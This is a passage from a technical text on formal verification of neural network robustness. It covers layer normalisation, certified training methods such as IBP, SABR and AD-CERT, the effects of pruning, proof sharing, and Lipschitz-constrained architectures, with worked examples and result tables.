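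They trained three versions of each model: one with standard layer normalisation, one with no normalisation, and one that subtracts the mean but does not divide by σ. The table gives their results for Yelp reviews. The radii are ℓ2 distances averaged over ten sentences. The last column gives the distance from the original word to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the prediction when it replaces the original, which is an upper bound on the true radius.

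| Layers | Normalisation | Accuracy (%) | Certified radius | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 91.7 | 0.019 | 15.4 |
| 1 | None | 91.4 | 0.447 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Without division | 91.5 | 0.483 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Standard | 92.0 | 0.002 | 15.5 |
| 2 | None | 91.5 | 0.154 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Without division | 91.5 | 0.149 | 1.1 |

Removing the division made the one-layer model's certified radius 25 times larger and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. It lowered the two-layer model's accuracy by half a percentage point. On a second set of reviews, the models without division were slightly more accurate than the standard ones.

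The version without division performs much like the version with no normalisation because its normalisation step is affine and folds into a neighbouring layer, as batch normalisation does. The two versions can represent the same functions and are equally easy to bound, so any difference between them comes from training.

The factor of 25 is harder to interpret because distances in the three models are not on the same scale. Each model learned its own embeddings, and the standard version also normalises them directly after the embedding layer. The nearest word that changes the prediction is about 15 times as far away in the standard model as in the other two. Relative to the distances between words, a radius of 0.019 is therefore probably a smaller change in the standard model than in the other two.

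To adjust for scale, we can divide each certified radius by the distance in the last column. For one layer, this gives 0.13 per cent for the standard model, 49 per cent without normalisation and 48 per cent without division, a gain of more than 300 times. But the last column may be a poor estimate of the true radius, since real words are sparse in the embedding space and a harmful perturbation need not land on one. If the standard model is very sensitive in directions where there are no words, its true radius could be far below 15.4. A gradient search would have given a tighter upper bound. The method certifies far less with standard layer normalisation, but without such a search it is unclear how much of the loss comes from loose bounds and how much from a less stable network.

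### What later work uses instead

The competition benchmark ViT (vision transformer) avoids the problem by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Its two networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify small colour photographs into ten classes. According to Kaulen and colleagues, one has two layers and an accuracy of 59.78 per cent, and the other has three layers and 62.21 per cent. The queries use an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, one brightness level of an ordinary digital image.

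These accuracies are modest, but batch normalisation may not be the cause. The designers also made the networks shallow and narrow and trained them against adversarial examples, both of which can lower accuracy, and the report includes no matching model with layer normalisation. A tool's success rate on this benchmark also wouldn't measure the share of all images it can certify, because the designers removed most images with known counterexamples and those that a CROWN-like method could verify easily.

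Liao and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison of accuracy. Their networks use one second of driving data to predict whether a car is about to leave its lane, and in which direction. They trained eight designs: transformers and ordinary feed-forward networks, each with two types of activation and with one or two layers. They tried each design with standard layer normalisation, with the version without division, and with no normalisation. Using no normalisation gave the highest accuracy in six of the eight. In their one-layer transformer with a piecewise linear form of attention (the step that mixes information from different moments), accuracy was 98.01 per cent with standard normalisation, 98.31 without division and 98.34 without any normalisation. Such differences may be due to chance, particularly as the paper reports its best results, but they give no sign that a network this small needs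 the division. Normalisation is more useful for training deep networks, so the result may not extend to them.

A designer can also keep values in a fixed range by applying a function to each coordinate separately, such as tanh(a·x) with a trained constant a. The slope of this function is at most a, and no coordinate affects another. A verifier can use the existing two-line relaxation for tanh, although the relaxation will still be loose if a is large and the inputs range over both signs. The network loses the property that multiplying a whole vector by a constant barely changes the normalised result.

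*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps standard layer normalisation in much larger networks, including GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that normalises its values before each attention step. The internal property to be verified is that an attention head, one of the parallel units in such a step, keeps giving the most weight to the same word. Using an analytically derived bound for the first layer, Zhang and colleagues certified this property in 70.2 per cent of cases at ε = 0.001, compared with 52.3 per cent for interval propagation. They found counterexamples in enough of the remaining cases that no sound method could certify more than 72.7 per cent. Useful certificates are therefore possible with layer normalisation when ε is small and only one normalisation precedes the property.

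The results for deeper layers and for the final output have a weaker basis. Zhang and colleagues extend the bounds through several layers by approximating those layers with a linear function and adding a term for the error. They estimate that term from 30 sampled inputs and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They describe the results as sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests. But a sample can miss the largest error, so these results are not certificates in the strict sense. The paper also gives an error bound that needs no sampling, but on a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

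## Training and pruning networks so that they are easier to verify

A verifier may take a second to check one network and run out of time on another of the same size and accuracy. Much of this difference comes from choices the designer makes before verification begins.

### What drives the cost of a proof

For an exact method, the number of unstable neurons usually matters more than the total number. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, give the example of a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, which is probably much easier to verify than a network with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. A larger ε widens every neuron's interval, so more intervals contain 0.

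For the same number of neurons, a deeper network can give the verifier many more cases to check. With five inputs, 300 neurons in a single layer divide the input space into at most about 20 billion regions. ACAS Xu's 300 neurons are in six layers of 50, and each layer can cut every existing region into as many as 2.4 million parts, so the upper limit rises to about 2 × 10³⁸. Trained networks stay far below these limits. Width has a larger effect than depth on the time needed to compute linear bounds. Doubling the depth multiplies CROWN's running time by about four, while doubling the width multiplies it by about eight.

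The application usually fixes the number of inputs. A designer can sometimes reduce this number by computing a few features first, but the certificate then covers changes to the features, not to the raw data. Designers have more freedom to choose the width, depth, activation function and whether to use normalisation. Training also affects how many neurons are unstable.

### A penalty on unstable neurons

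Xiao and colleagues add a term to the training loss for every ReLU neuron with lower limit l and upper limit u:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

They sum this over all neurons and multiply the sum by a chosen weight. The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. Its sign alone is constant almost everywhere, so it would give gradient descent no direction. The tanh replaces the sudden change of sign with a slope.

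Writing the limits in terms of the interval's midpoint μ and half-width r shows what the slope does:

l·u = (μ − r)(μ + r) = μ² − r²

Gradient descent can lower the penalty by moving the midpoint away from 0 or by narrowing the interval, and either change brings the interval closer to lying on one side of 0. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.7, each hidden neuron has limits −0.4 and 2.4, so l·u is −0.96 and the penalty is −0.04. Adding 0.4 to a neuron's bias moves its limits to 0 and 2.8, which makes the neuron stable and lowers its penalty to −0.76.

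The curve is steepest at l·u = −1 and almost flat far from it. The penalty's gradient is therefore almost zero for a neuron with limits −5 and 5, and training can leave that neuron unstable if the task requires it. The penalty also depends on scale, which is a weakness. Multiplying both weights of a hidden neuron by 0.7 changes its limits to −0.28 and 1.68 and lowers the penalty to −0.49, but the neuron is as unstable as before.

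Training needs l and u, the lower and upper limits on each neuron's input, at every step, so Xiao and colleagues compute them with interval propagation. These limits can be too wide but never too narrow, so every unstable neuron receives a penalty. For smaller networks, they refine the limits by letting shared terms cancel when neurons are always on. In the third layer of their digit classifiers, the plain limits overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 128.5 per cent, and the refined limits by less than 36.8 per cent.

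Their experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table shows results for a digit classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Each row adds one step to the row above it. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves stable.

| Training step | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Proved (%) | Average solving time (s) |
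|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17 | 19.00 | 2,970 |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | 99.00 | 82.17 | 22.0 |
| Weights below 0.001 set to 0 | 98.99 | 89.13 | 11.7 |
| ReLUs that rarely change state removed | 98.94 | 91.58 | 6.4 |
| Stability penalty | 98.68 | 94.33 | 0.49 |

Adversarial training, the starting point, means training on inputs that an attack has altered. For the adversarial training row, the verifier ran on only 100 images with a limit of one hour each, compared with all 10,000 images and 120 seconds each for the other rows.

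The largest gain came from the penalty on the size of the weights, a standard technique that drives many of them to 0. The stability penalty then made solving 13 times faster, but the total time fell by much less because the verifier also needed 4 to 10 seconds to set up each problem, which the solving times omit. A network trained with a heavier stability penalty had 16 per cent as many unstable neurons as one trained without the penalty, and the verifier solved its queries 65 times faster, but the network was one percentage point less accurate.

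The stability penalty reduced accuracy more on photographs. At ε = 8/255, it raised the share of images proved stable from 7.09 to 20.27 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy from 50.69 to 40.45 per cent. The share of images that withstood an attack also fell, from 31.28 to 26.78 per cent. The network without the penalty may well have been stable on more images, but the verifier could not prove it in the time available.

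For digits at ε = 0.3, a larger network trained with the penalty withstood the attack on 93.25 per cent of images, compared with 92.05 per cent for the smaller one. However, the verifier proved stability on only 59.60 per cent of images for the larger network, compared with 80.68 per cent for the smaller. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers trained the larger network with looser limits.

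Xiao and colleagues obtained these results in 2018 with MIPVerify, the fastest verifier they knew of, running on eight processor cores. Current tools would verify the same networks faster, though an unstable neuron still takes more computation than a stable one.

### Certified training

The stability penalty makes proofs faster without using the quantity to be proved. Certified training puts a bound on the margin directly into the loss. The usual loss for a classifier, the cross-entropy, depends only on the margins:

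loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ))

The sum in the loss covers all rival classes, and the loss falls as the margins grow. Ideally, training for stability would minimise the highest loss in the ball, but finding that loss is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which can be lower than the true maximum. Certified training replaces each margin with a lower bound, usually from interval propagation, so its loss can be higher than the true maximum but never lower.

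For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.7, the values are:

| Margin taken from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference input | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Worst input in the square | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Best linear bound | −0.043 | 0.71 |
| Interval bound | −0.9 | 1.24 |

Interval propagation consists of matrix products and simple comparisons, so gradients pass through it as they do through the network itself.

Training at the full radius from the first step tends to fail. In an untrained network the intervals can be so wide that the easiest way to lower the loss is to shrink all the weights, which gives every input nearly the same scores. Gowal and colleagues, who established the method, therefore raised ε from 0 to its target over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting the emphasis in the loss from the ordinary term to the interval term. Later researchers shortened the schedule with better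 starting weights and an extra penalty that keeps the early intervals from growing too wide.

*BernBRS* (2026) starts training with the perturbation radius ε at a tenth of its target. After each pass, the schedule multiplies ε by 1.25 if the network's certified accuracy on 2,000 test images is at least 0.8, and by 0.8 otherwise. Reaching the target takes at least 11 passes. Because the schedule depends on accuracy on these test images, the final accuracy on them is not an independent measurement.

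Interval training alone often costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, so newer methods mix it with attacks:

- MTL-IBP (IBP stands for interval bound propagation) takes a weighted average of the two losses. With a weight of 0.1 on the interval loss, the example above gives 0.1 × 1.24 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.70.
- SABR computes interval bounds on a small box around the attack's worst input. Suppose the box has a tenth of the full radius and its centre is (1, −0.63), so that it just fits inside the square. The interval bound on the margin is then −0.04 instead of −0.9.
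- TAPS splits the network in two. It propagates intervals through the first part and runs an attack on the second, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of the intervals' overestimate.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) adds a teacher, a network of the same design already trained adversarially. The method, AD-CERT, combines the interval loss with a term that pulls the new network's output on an attacked input towards the teacher's output on the clean one. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target for each margin, whereas the usual attack loss rewards larger margins without limit.

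The mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid, because a sound verifier checks the finished network regardless of how it was trained.

### Why loose bounds can train better networks

Melis and colleagues report that training methods using tighter linear relaxations have consistently done worse than interval training, even though tighter bounds describe the worst case more accurately. They cite two explanations from earlier research.

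Tighter relaxations can make the loss jump during training. CROWN sets the slope of its lower line by comparing u with |l|, where l and u are the lower and upper limits on a neuron's input. If the limits are −1 and 1.01, the slope is 1 and the lower limit on the neuron's output is −1. If training reduces u to 0.99, the slope becomes 0 and so does the lower limit on the output. A tiny change in the weights has moved the bound by 1, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The lower limit from interval arithmetic, max(0, l), is 0 in both cases and always changes continuously.

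The other explanation is that interval training changes the network until interval bounds are nearly tight. A variant of the two-neuron network shows the mechanism:

z1 = a·x1 + x2 + (1 − a)

z2 = a·x1 − x2 + (1 − a)

With a = 1 this is the original network. For any a, both neurons receive 1 at the reference input (1, 0), and while they are stable the margin is 2·x2 + 1.5, because the terms in x1 cancel. Linear bounds give 1.5 − 2ε whatever the value of a, so training with them has no reason to change it. Interval propagation cannot see the cancellation and gives

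m ≥ 1.5 − 2ε(1 + a)

Interval training therefore pushes a towards 0. At a = 0, interval propagation certifies a radius of 0.75, the full true radius, up from 0.375 for the original network.

However, the simpler network does not match the original on every input. At (0, −0.9), the original has a margin of 0.6 and the new one has a margin of −0.3, so they predict different classes. If the original's prediction is correct there, making the network easier to verify has reduced its accuracy. A network trained in this way cannot use combinations of neurons whose shared inputs cancel, even when the task requires them.

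In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs keep their predictions when a few pixels change arbitrarily. Their results fit this account. For an ordinarily trained network, they proved 13.0 per cent of one set of queries with intervals and 54.3 per cent with zonotopes. For a network with certified training against altered patches, they proved 97.7 per cent with intervals and 95.2 per cent with zonotopes. The networks also differ in size, but that would not explain why intervals, the looser method, caught up with zonotopes.

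The advantage of training with loose bounds depends on the perturbation radius. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, examined CROWN-IBP, which starts with partly linear bounds and gradually replaces them with intervals. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a nearly complete switch to intervals was essential for high certified accuracy. At ε = 2/255, keeping a large share of the tighter bounds worked better. Intervals lose less precision at small radii, so training has less imprecision to correct.

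### The best results so far

The next table gives the leading results from the comparison by Melis and colleagues. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves stable within the ℓ∞ radius. CC-DIST is another method from 2026 that trains a network using a teacher.

| Images | ε | Method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
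|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25 | 98.53 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | CC-DIST | 55.13 | 35.52 |

SortNet, a non-ReLU network from 2022, has layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The next section explains this approach.

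Progress since plain interval training has been greater for small perturbations than for large ones. On CIFAR-10, plain interval training reaches a certified accuracy of 55.99 per cent at a perturbation size of 2/255, nine percentage points below AD-CERT. At 8/255 it reaches 35.28 per cent, about half a point below AD-CERT.

Kaulen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by running 300 automated trials per method and benchmark to compare the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Most papers report only one combination of the settings that control this trade-off. At 2/255, SABR was generally best for ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP gave the strongest certificates by a small margin. At 8/255, all the methods tested, including plain interval training, performed about equally well.

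They also found that researchers commonly choose settings using the test images, and they did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, every method did worse. Published figures therefore probably overstate how well these methods perform on new data, including the figures for older methods that Melis and colleagues took from a benchmark tuned on its test images.

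Verifying the trained networks also takes a long time. For the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, verification took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights, usually the smallest, to 0 and then retrains the rest. Pruned networks take less memory to store and less computation to run. Pruning might also make proofs easier, since Xiao and colleagues gained so much from sparse weights.

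In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (January 2026) tested how pruning affects verification, using ResNet4, a small image classifier. Some networks classified MNIST digits, and others detected frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Le and Cao trained ten networks for each task and pruned between 10 and 80 per cent of the weights in the convolutional layers, which hold about 99 per cent of all weights. They retrained each network until it reached a fixed accuracy, 99.4 per cent for digits and 84 per cent for frost, so that accuracy differences could not explain the results. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

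The table shows how many of the 100 images the verifier proved stable, as an average over ten networks with the standard deviation.

| Weights pruned | Digits, ε = 0.006 | Digits, ε = 0.008 | Frost, ε = 0.0003 | Frost, ε = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 ± 22.3 | 22.3 ± 20.5 | 77.3 ± 6.0 | 39.1 ± 11.8 |
| 20% | 75.0 ± 19.5 | 11.8 ± 13.1 | 77.6 ± 7.4 | 36.5 ± 12.8 |
| 40% | 84.4 ± 13.5 | 25.1 ± 24.8 | 79.8 ± 3.6 | 35.6 ± 14.8 |
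| 70% | 65.9 ± 20.3 | 10.8 ± 14.0 | 82.1 ± 2.1 | 39.1 ± 8.5 |
| 80% | 51.2 ± 16.8 | 2.1 ± 4.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 | 37.9 ± 9.7 |

Le and Cao conclude that the best pruning ratio is 40 to 50 per cent for digits and 70 to 80 per cent for frost, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. At ε = 0.006, pruning 40 per cent raised the digit average by 2.8 images, while networks of the same kind differed from one another by far more. Pruning 20 per cent lowered the average, which is hard to reconcile with a real benefit at 40. The frost gain at the smallest radius is more convincing but disappears at the largest. The clearest result is that pruning 80 per cent made the digit networks much harder to certify.

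Sparse weights helped Xiao and colleagues so much more partly because their verifier solved linear programs, which shrink when weights are removed. α,β-CROWN works mostly with matrix products on a graphics processor, where scattered zeros save little computation. Xiao and colleagues' penalty also made the remaining weights smaller during training, which narrows the intervals. By contrast, removing only weights that are already close to 0 hardly changes the intervals. Removing whole neurons would help either kind of verifier.

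Pruning also affects certification much less than the training loss does. Even the best pruned digit networks in this study can be certified on few digits at ε = 0.008, whereas certified training allows 94 per cent of digits to be certified at ε = 0.3. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) trains networks for certification while pruning them or storing their weights with fewer bits.

A pruned network is a new function, so certificates for the original do not carry over. One can verify the pruned network from scratch or compare the two. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, prove that the compact network is right wherever the original is right. To do so, they show that for the correct class and every rival,

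m_compact(x) − m_original(x) > 0

for every x in the ball. A linear program bounds this difference using relaxations of both networks at once. Treating them together matters because they share the input. If the two margins were 2·x2 + 1.6 and 2·x2 + 1.5, their difference would always be 0.1. Separate bounds would pair the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other and give 0.1 − 4ε, which is negative beyond ε = 0.025.

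The comparison can succeed even when neither network is stable on the whole ball. This suits wearable medical sensors that run a reduced version of a larger network, one of the uses Baninajjar and colleagues have in mind. But the comparison gives no guarantee for inputs that the original network gets wrong, so the reduced network can repeat those mistakes.

### Reusing proofs across nearby queries

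Some properties require thousands of similar proofs. For example, to show that a prediction stays the same under arbitrary changes to any three pixels of an image, a verifier has to cover every choice of three pixels. Consecutive queries often produce similar intervals inside the network, so part of one proof may be reusable in another.

The shared part, called a template, is a box of values at a hidden layer for which the verifier has already proved the property. If a later query's intervals at that layer lie inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In the two-neuron network, the ball of radius 0.35 around (1, 0) gives both hidden neurons outputs between 0.3 and 1.7, and hence a margin of at least 0.3 − 1.7 + 1.5 = 0.1. The ball of radius 0.2 around (0.9, 0.1) gives one neuron outputs between 0.6 and 1.4 and the other outputs between 0.4 and 1.2. Both ranges lie inside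 the first box, so the prediction is stable there too.

In August 2026, Das and colleagues asked when this saves time. They explain that a template must contain the intervals of every query it covers, so any neuron that is unstable in one of the queries is also unstable in the template. If different queries make different neurons unstable, a template that covers many queries has all of these unstable neurons and becomes too loose to prove anything. They therefore measure the share of neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a given percentage of the queries.

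The experiments used networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with six methods. Templates generally covered more queries in later layers, and more in networks with certified training than in those with ordinary or adversarial training. Joint stability predicted most, but not all, of this pattern. In the early layers of ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, many neurons were jointly stable, but templates still covered few queries because the intervals did not line up.

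Reusing templates can also save only a limited amount of work. If a network's seven layers take equally long to verify and templates after the second layer cover 90 per cent of the queries, reuse saves at most 0.9 × 5/7, or 64 per cent, of the work. This is a speedup of at most 2.8 times, before counting the time to build and check the templates.

Das and colleagues wrote a program, FastCert, that tries 200 sample queries per image and then decides which layers, if any, should have templates. In tests with 750,000 queries per network, it ran up to 2.1 times as fast as verification without templates. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier policy that always used the same two layers. Where templates could not help, FastCert slowed verification by 1.6 per cent on average, compared with 10.1 per cent for the fixed policy. These modest savings apply to incomplete verifiers running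 many queries around one image, so a designer who needs a single certificate gains nothing from them.

### Architectures built for analysis

A designer can also choose a form of network whose structure makes proofs simpler. A two-level lattice network computes several affine functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and returns the maximum of those minima. The two-neuron network has an equivalent lattice form:

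m = max( min(1.5, 1.5 − x1 + x2), min(1.5 + x1 + x2, 1.5 + 2·x2) )

Because the output is a maximum, it is positive wherever at least one group is positive. At ε = 0.7 the functions in the second group are at least 1.1 and 0.1, so the margin is at least 0.1 on the whole square. The same two calculations certify every ε below 0.75, the true radius, without any relaxation or splitting.

Some proofs are longer because different groups are positive in different parts of the ball, and the verifier must show that those parts together cover it. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions to check grows only polynomially with the number of affine functions. Upper limits are easier to prove because each group needs only one linear program to show that its minimum never exceeds the limit.

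The lattice form can represent every continuous piecewise linear function, but it can become very large. The four affine functions above correspond to the four on/off patterns of two neurons, and a network with n neurons may need up to 2ⁿ affine functions. The largest lattice network in TLL Verify Bench has tens of millions of parameters for only two inputs. Lattice networks are also awkward to train, because for each input the gradient reaches only the one affine function that currently determines the output.

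Binarised networks, like those in the traffic-sign benchmark, simplify the arithmetic instead. After the first layer, all values and most weights are −1 or 1, so a neuron only counts how many of its inputs match its weights and compares the count with a threshold. A computer can do this without rounding, and a solver for logical formulas can represent it directly. The networks also need little memory.

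Networks with sign activations are not continuous, however. For a ReLU whose input lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the triangle relaxation is at most 0.005 high. For a sign function with the same input limits, the output can be −1 or 1, so any convex relaxation has to allow for almost the full difference of 2. Linear bounds are therefore much less useful. The sign function's slope is also 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so attacks and training both need a substitute for its gradient. The German traffic-sign network shows that a classifier can still be reasonably accurate under this restriction, but without an ordinary network trained for the same task, the loss of accuracy is unknown.

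*BernBRS* concerns a third design, the Bernstein network, whose activation functions are polynomials with trainable coefficients. In the Bernstein form, a polynomial's values on its interval always lie between its smallest and largest coefficients. A verifier can therefore get a range from the coefficients without searching for the polynomial's maximum and minimum, though the range may be wider than necessary.

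### The price in accuracy

Comparing AD-CERT networks with their teachers gives the most direct evidence on whether a network that is easy to verify has to be less accurate. Each pair has the same architecture, and the teacher went through adversarial training only. The attack column gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks.

| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Withstood attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
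|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43 | 93.83 | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

The entries of "about 0" rest on only ten images per teacher, none of which α,β-CROWN could verify within 1,000 seconds.

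The objection is weak for digits, where certified training lowers accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points and yields certificates for 94 per cent of the images. The certified network even withstood attacks slightly more often. The objection is serious for photographs at 8/255, where the certified network misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images. Part of that inaccuracy comes from demanding stability at a larger radius, since the teacher for 8/255 is already 15 points less accurate than the teacher for 2/255, although neither is verifiable. Certified training then lowers accuracy by another 20 points.

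Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so a network that always gave the same answer would score just 10 per cent on ten equally common classes.

Many small networks can be verified without special training. The ACAS Xu networks had none, and three verifiers still settled every competition query about them. For a network with few inputs and a few hundred neurons, it makes sense to train normally first and see what a verifier can prove. If too many answers are "unknown", a penalty on the size of the weights is the easiest remedy to try. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points and raised the proved share from 19 to 82 per cent. If that is not enough, the stability penalty and certified training can follow. Because accuracy falls as the training radius grows, the radius should match the noise that the inputs will contain in use.

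## Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The methods described so far repeat most of their work for every new reference input. A designer can instead bound the network's Lipschitz constant once and use that bound for every certificate. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between any two inputs.

### The margin divided by the constant

Suppose the margin m has Lipschitz constant L in the chosen norm. Moving from the reference input a to another input x can then lower the margin by at most L times the distance:

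m(x) ≥ m(a) − L‖x − a‖

The right-hand side is positive whenever the distance is less than m(a)/L, so m(a)/L is a certified radius. With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of their ratios. An upper bound on L also gives a valid radius, but a smaller one.

For a ReLU network, L is the largest dual norm of the gradient over the on/off patterns that occur. The two-neuron network has four patterns, with gradients (0, 2), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). For the ℓ∞ ball, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values, so L = 2. The margin at the reference input (1, 0) is 1.5, so the certified radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75. This equals the true radius because the margin falls at the maximum rate of 2 all the way from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75).

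At other inputs the same constant is too pessimistic, because it describes the steepest part of the network even when that part is far from the input. At (−3, 0) both neurons are off and the margin is again 1.5, so the certified radius is again 0.75. But the margin is flat around this point, and the true radius is 2.25.

The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) states the certificate using the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. One score can fall while another rises, so the certificate divides by an extra factor of √2 for ℓ2 or 2 for ℓ∞. In the two-neuron network, the vector of scores has constant 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, so this version certifies only 1.5/(2 × 2) = 0.375. Bounding the margin directly is better because shared inputs can cancel.

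### Why the easy bound is too large

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a program can bound L by multiplying them. In the ℓ∞ norm, the constant of an affine layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Both affine layers of the two-neuron network have constant 2, and ReLU has constant 1. The product is 4, so the certified radius is 0.375.

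The layer product assumes that one input change can produce the worst case in every layer at once. Here it pairs the largest change in z1 with an equal and opposite change in z2, which no single input change can produce. Interval propagation has the same flaw and certifies the same 0.375. It is never looser than the layer product, though, because it keeps a width for each neuron, while a layer norm keeps only the largest. In deep networks these errors multiply, so overestimating by a factor of 2 in each of six layers makes the bound 64 times too large.

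Computing the exact constant would avoid the overestimate, but it is as hard as exact verification. We can add a ReLU after the output of any single-output network g that is not positive at some input we have tried. If g is never positive, the new network always returns 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If g is positive anywhere, the constant is greater than 0. Computing the exact constant therefore also decides whether g is ever positive. With a few more ReLUs to confine the inputs to a box, questions of this kind include the 3-SAT problems that Katz and colleagues used to prove verification NP-complete.

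### Layers that preserve length

The layer product can equal the true Lipschitz constant, as it does for the two-neuron network in the ℓ2 norm. The first layer stretches every vector by exactly √2, because its matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which preserves length. The last layer stretches vectors by at most √2. The product is therefore 2, which is also the network's true ℓ2 constant.

A general matrix stretches some directions more than others. Its singular values are the stretch factors along its principal directions, and the largest, the spectral norm, is its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm gives a layer with constant 1, but every direction with a smaller singular value then shrinks. After several such layers, the scores may barely change with the input, which leaves small margins. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values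 are 1.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep weights orthogonal during training:

- A penalty in the loss pulls each matrix W towards WᵀW = I. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the constant is not guaranteed to be 1.
- A formula turns unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For two neurons, a single parameter t can define the rotation by angle t. Every value of t is allowed, so ordinary gradient descent works, and the program can store the finished matrix after training.
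- The optimiser moves only among orthogonal matrices, for instance by multiplying W by a small rotation at each step.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) apply a correction repeatedly. Each step replaces every singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. They run two or three steps at a time during training and at least 15 at the end, when the constraint has to hold tightly.

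*Orthogonium* (2026) describes a software library of these layers that runs only about 10 per cent slower than ordinary convolutions on large images. For the ℓ∞ norm, a designer instead keeps the sum of absolute weights in each row at or below 1. SortNet, which had the highest certified accuracy on photographs at 8/255 in the previous section's table, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in that norm.

Some operations do not fit this scheme. Layer normalisation can be extremely steep, as an earlier section showed, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies parts of the input by each other. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

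### What ReLU loses

ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but it doesn't preserve length: when a neuron is off, its part of the signal disappears. This matters even for the absolute value of a single input, which a ReLU network can compute as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first layer turns x into (x, −x) and has ℓ2 norm √2. The last layer adds two numbers and also has norm √2. The product of the norms is 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 leaves a network that computes |x|/2, which halves the margin.

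Rearranging the layers cannot fully fix this. Anil and colleagues prove that if such a network has weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1 and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it is linear. A nonlinear network under the same norm limit must therefore have a smaller gradient over part of its input space. The same holds for tanh, the sigmoid and any other nondecreasing, 1-Lipschitz activation applied to each neuron separately.

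Their alternative, GroupSort, divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length. With groups of two, GroupSort replaces each pair of values with the larger and the smaller. To compute |x|, the first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have norm 1. Anil and colleagues prove that networks of this type can approximate any function with a single output and Lipschitz constant 1. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for the ℓ∞ norm and does not transfer immediately to ℓ2.

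ReLU can also work if the layer adds its input back to its output, since

|x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x)

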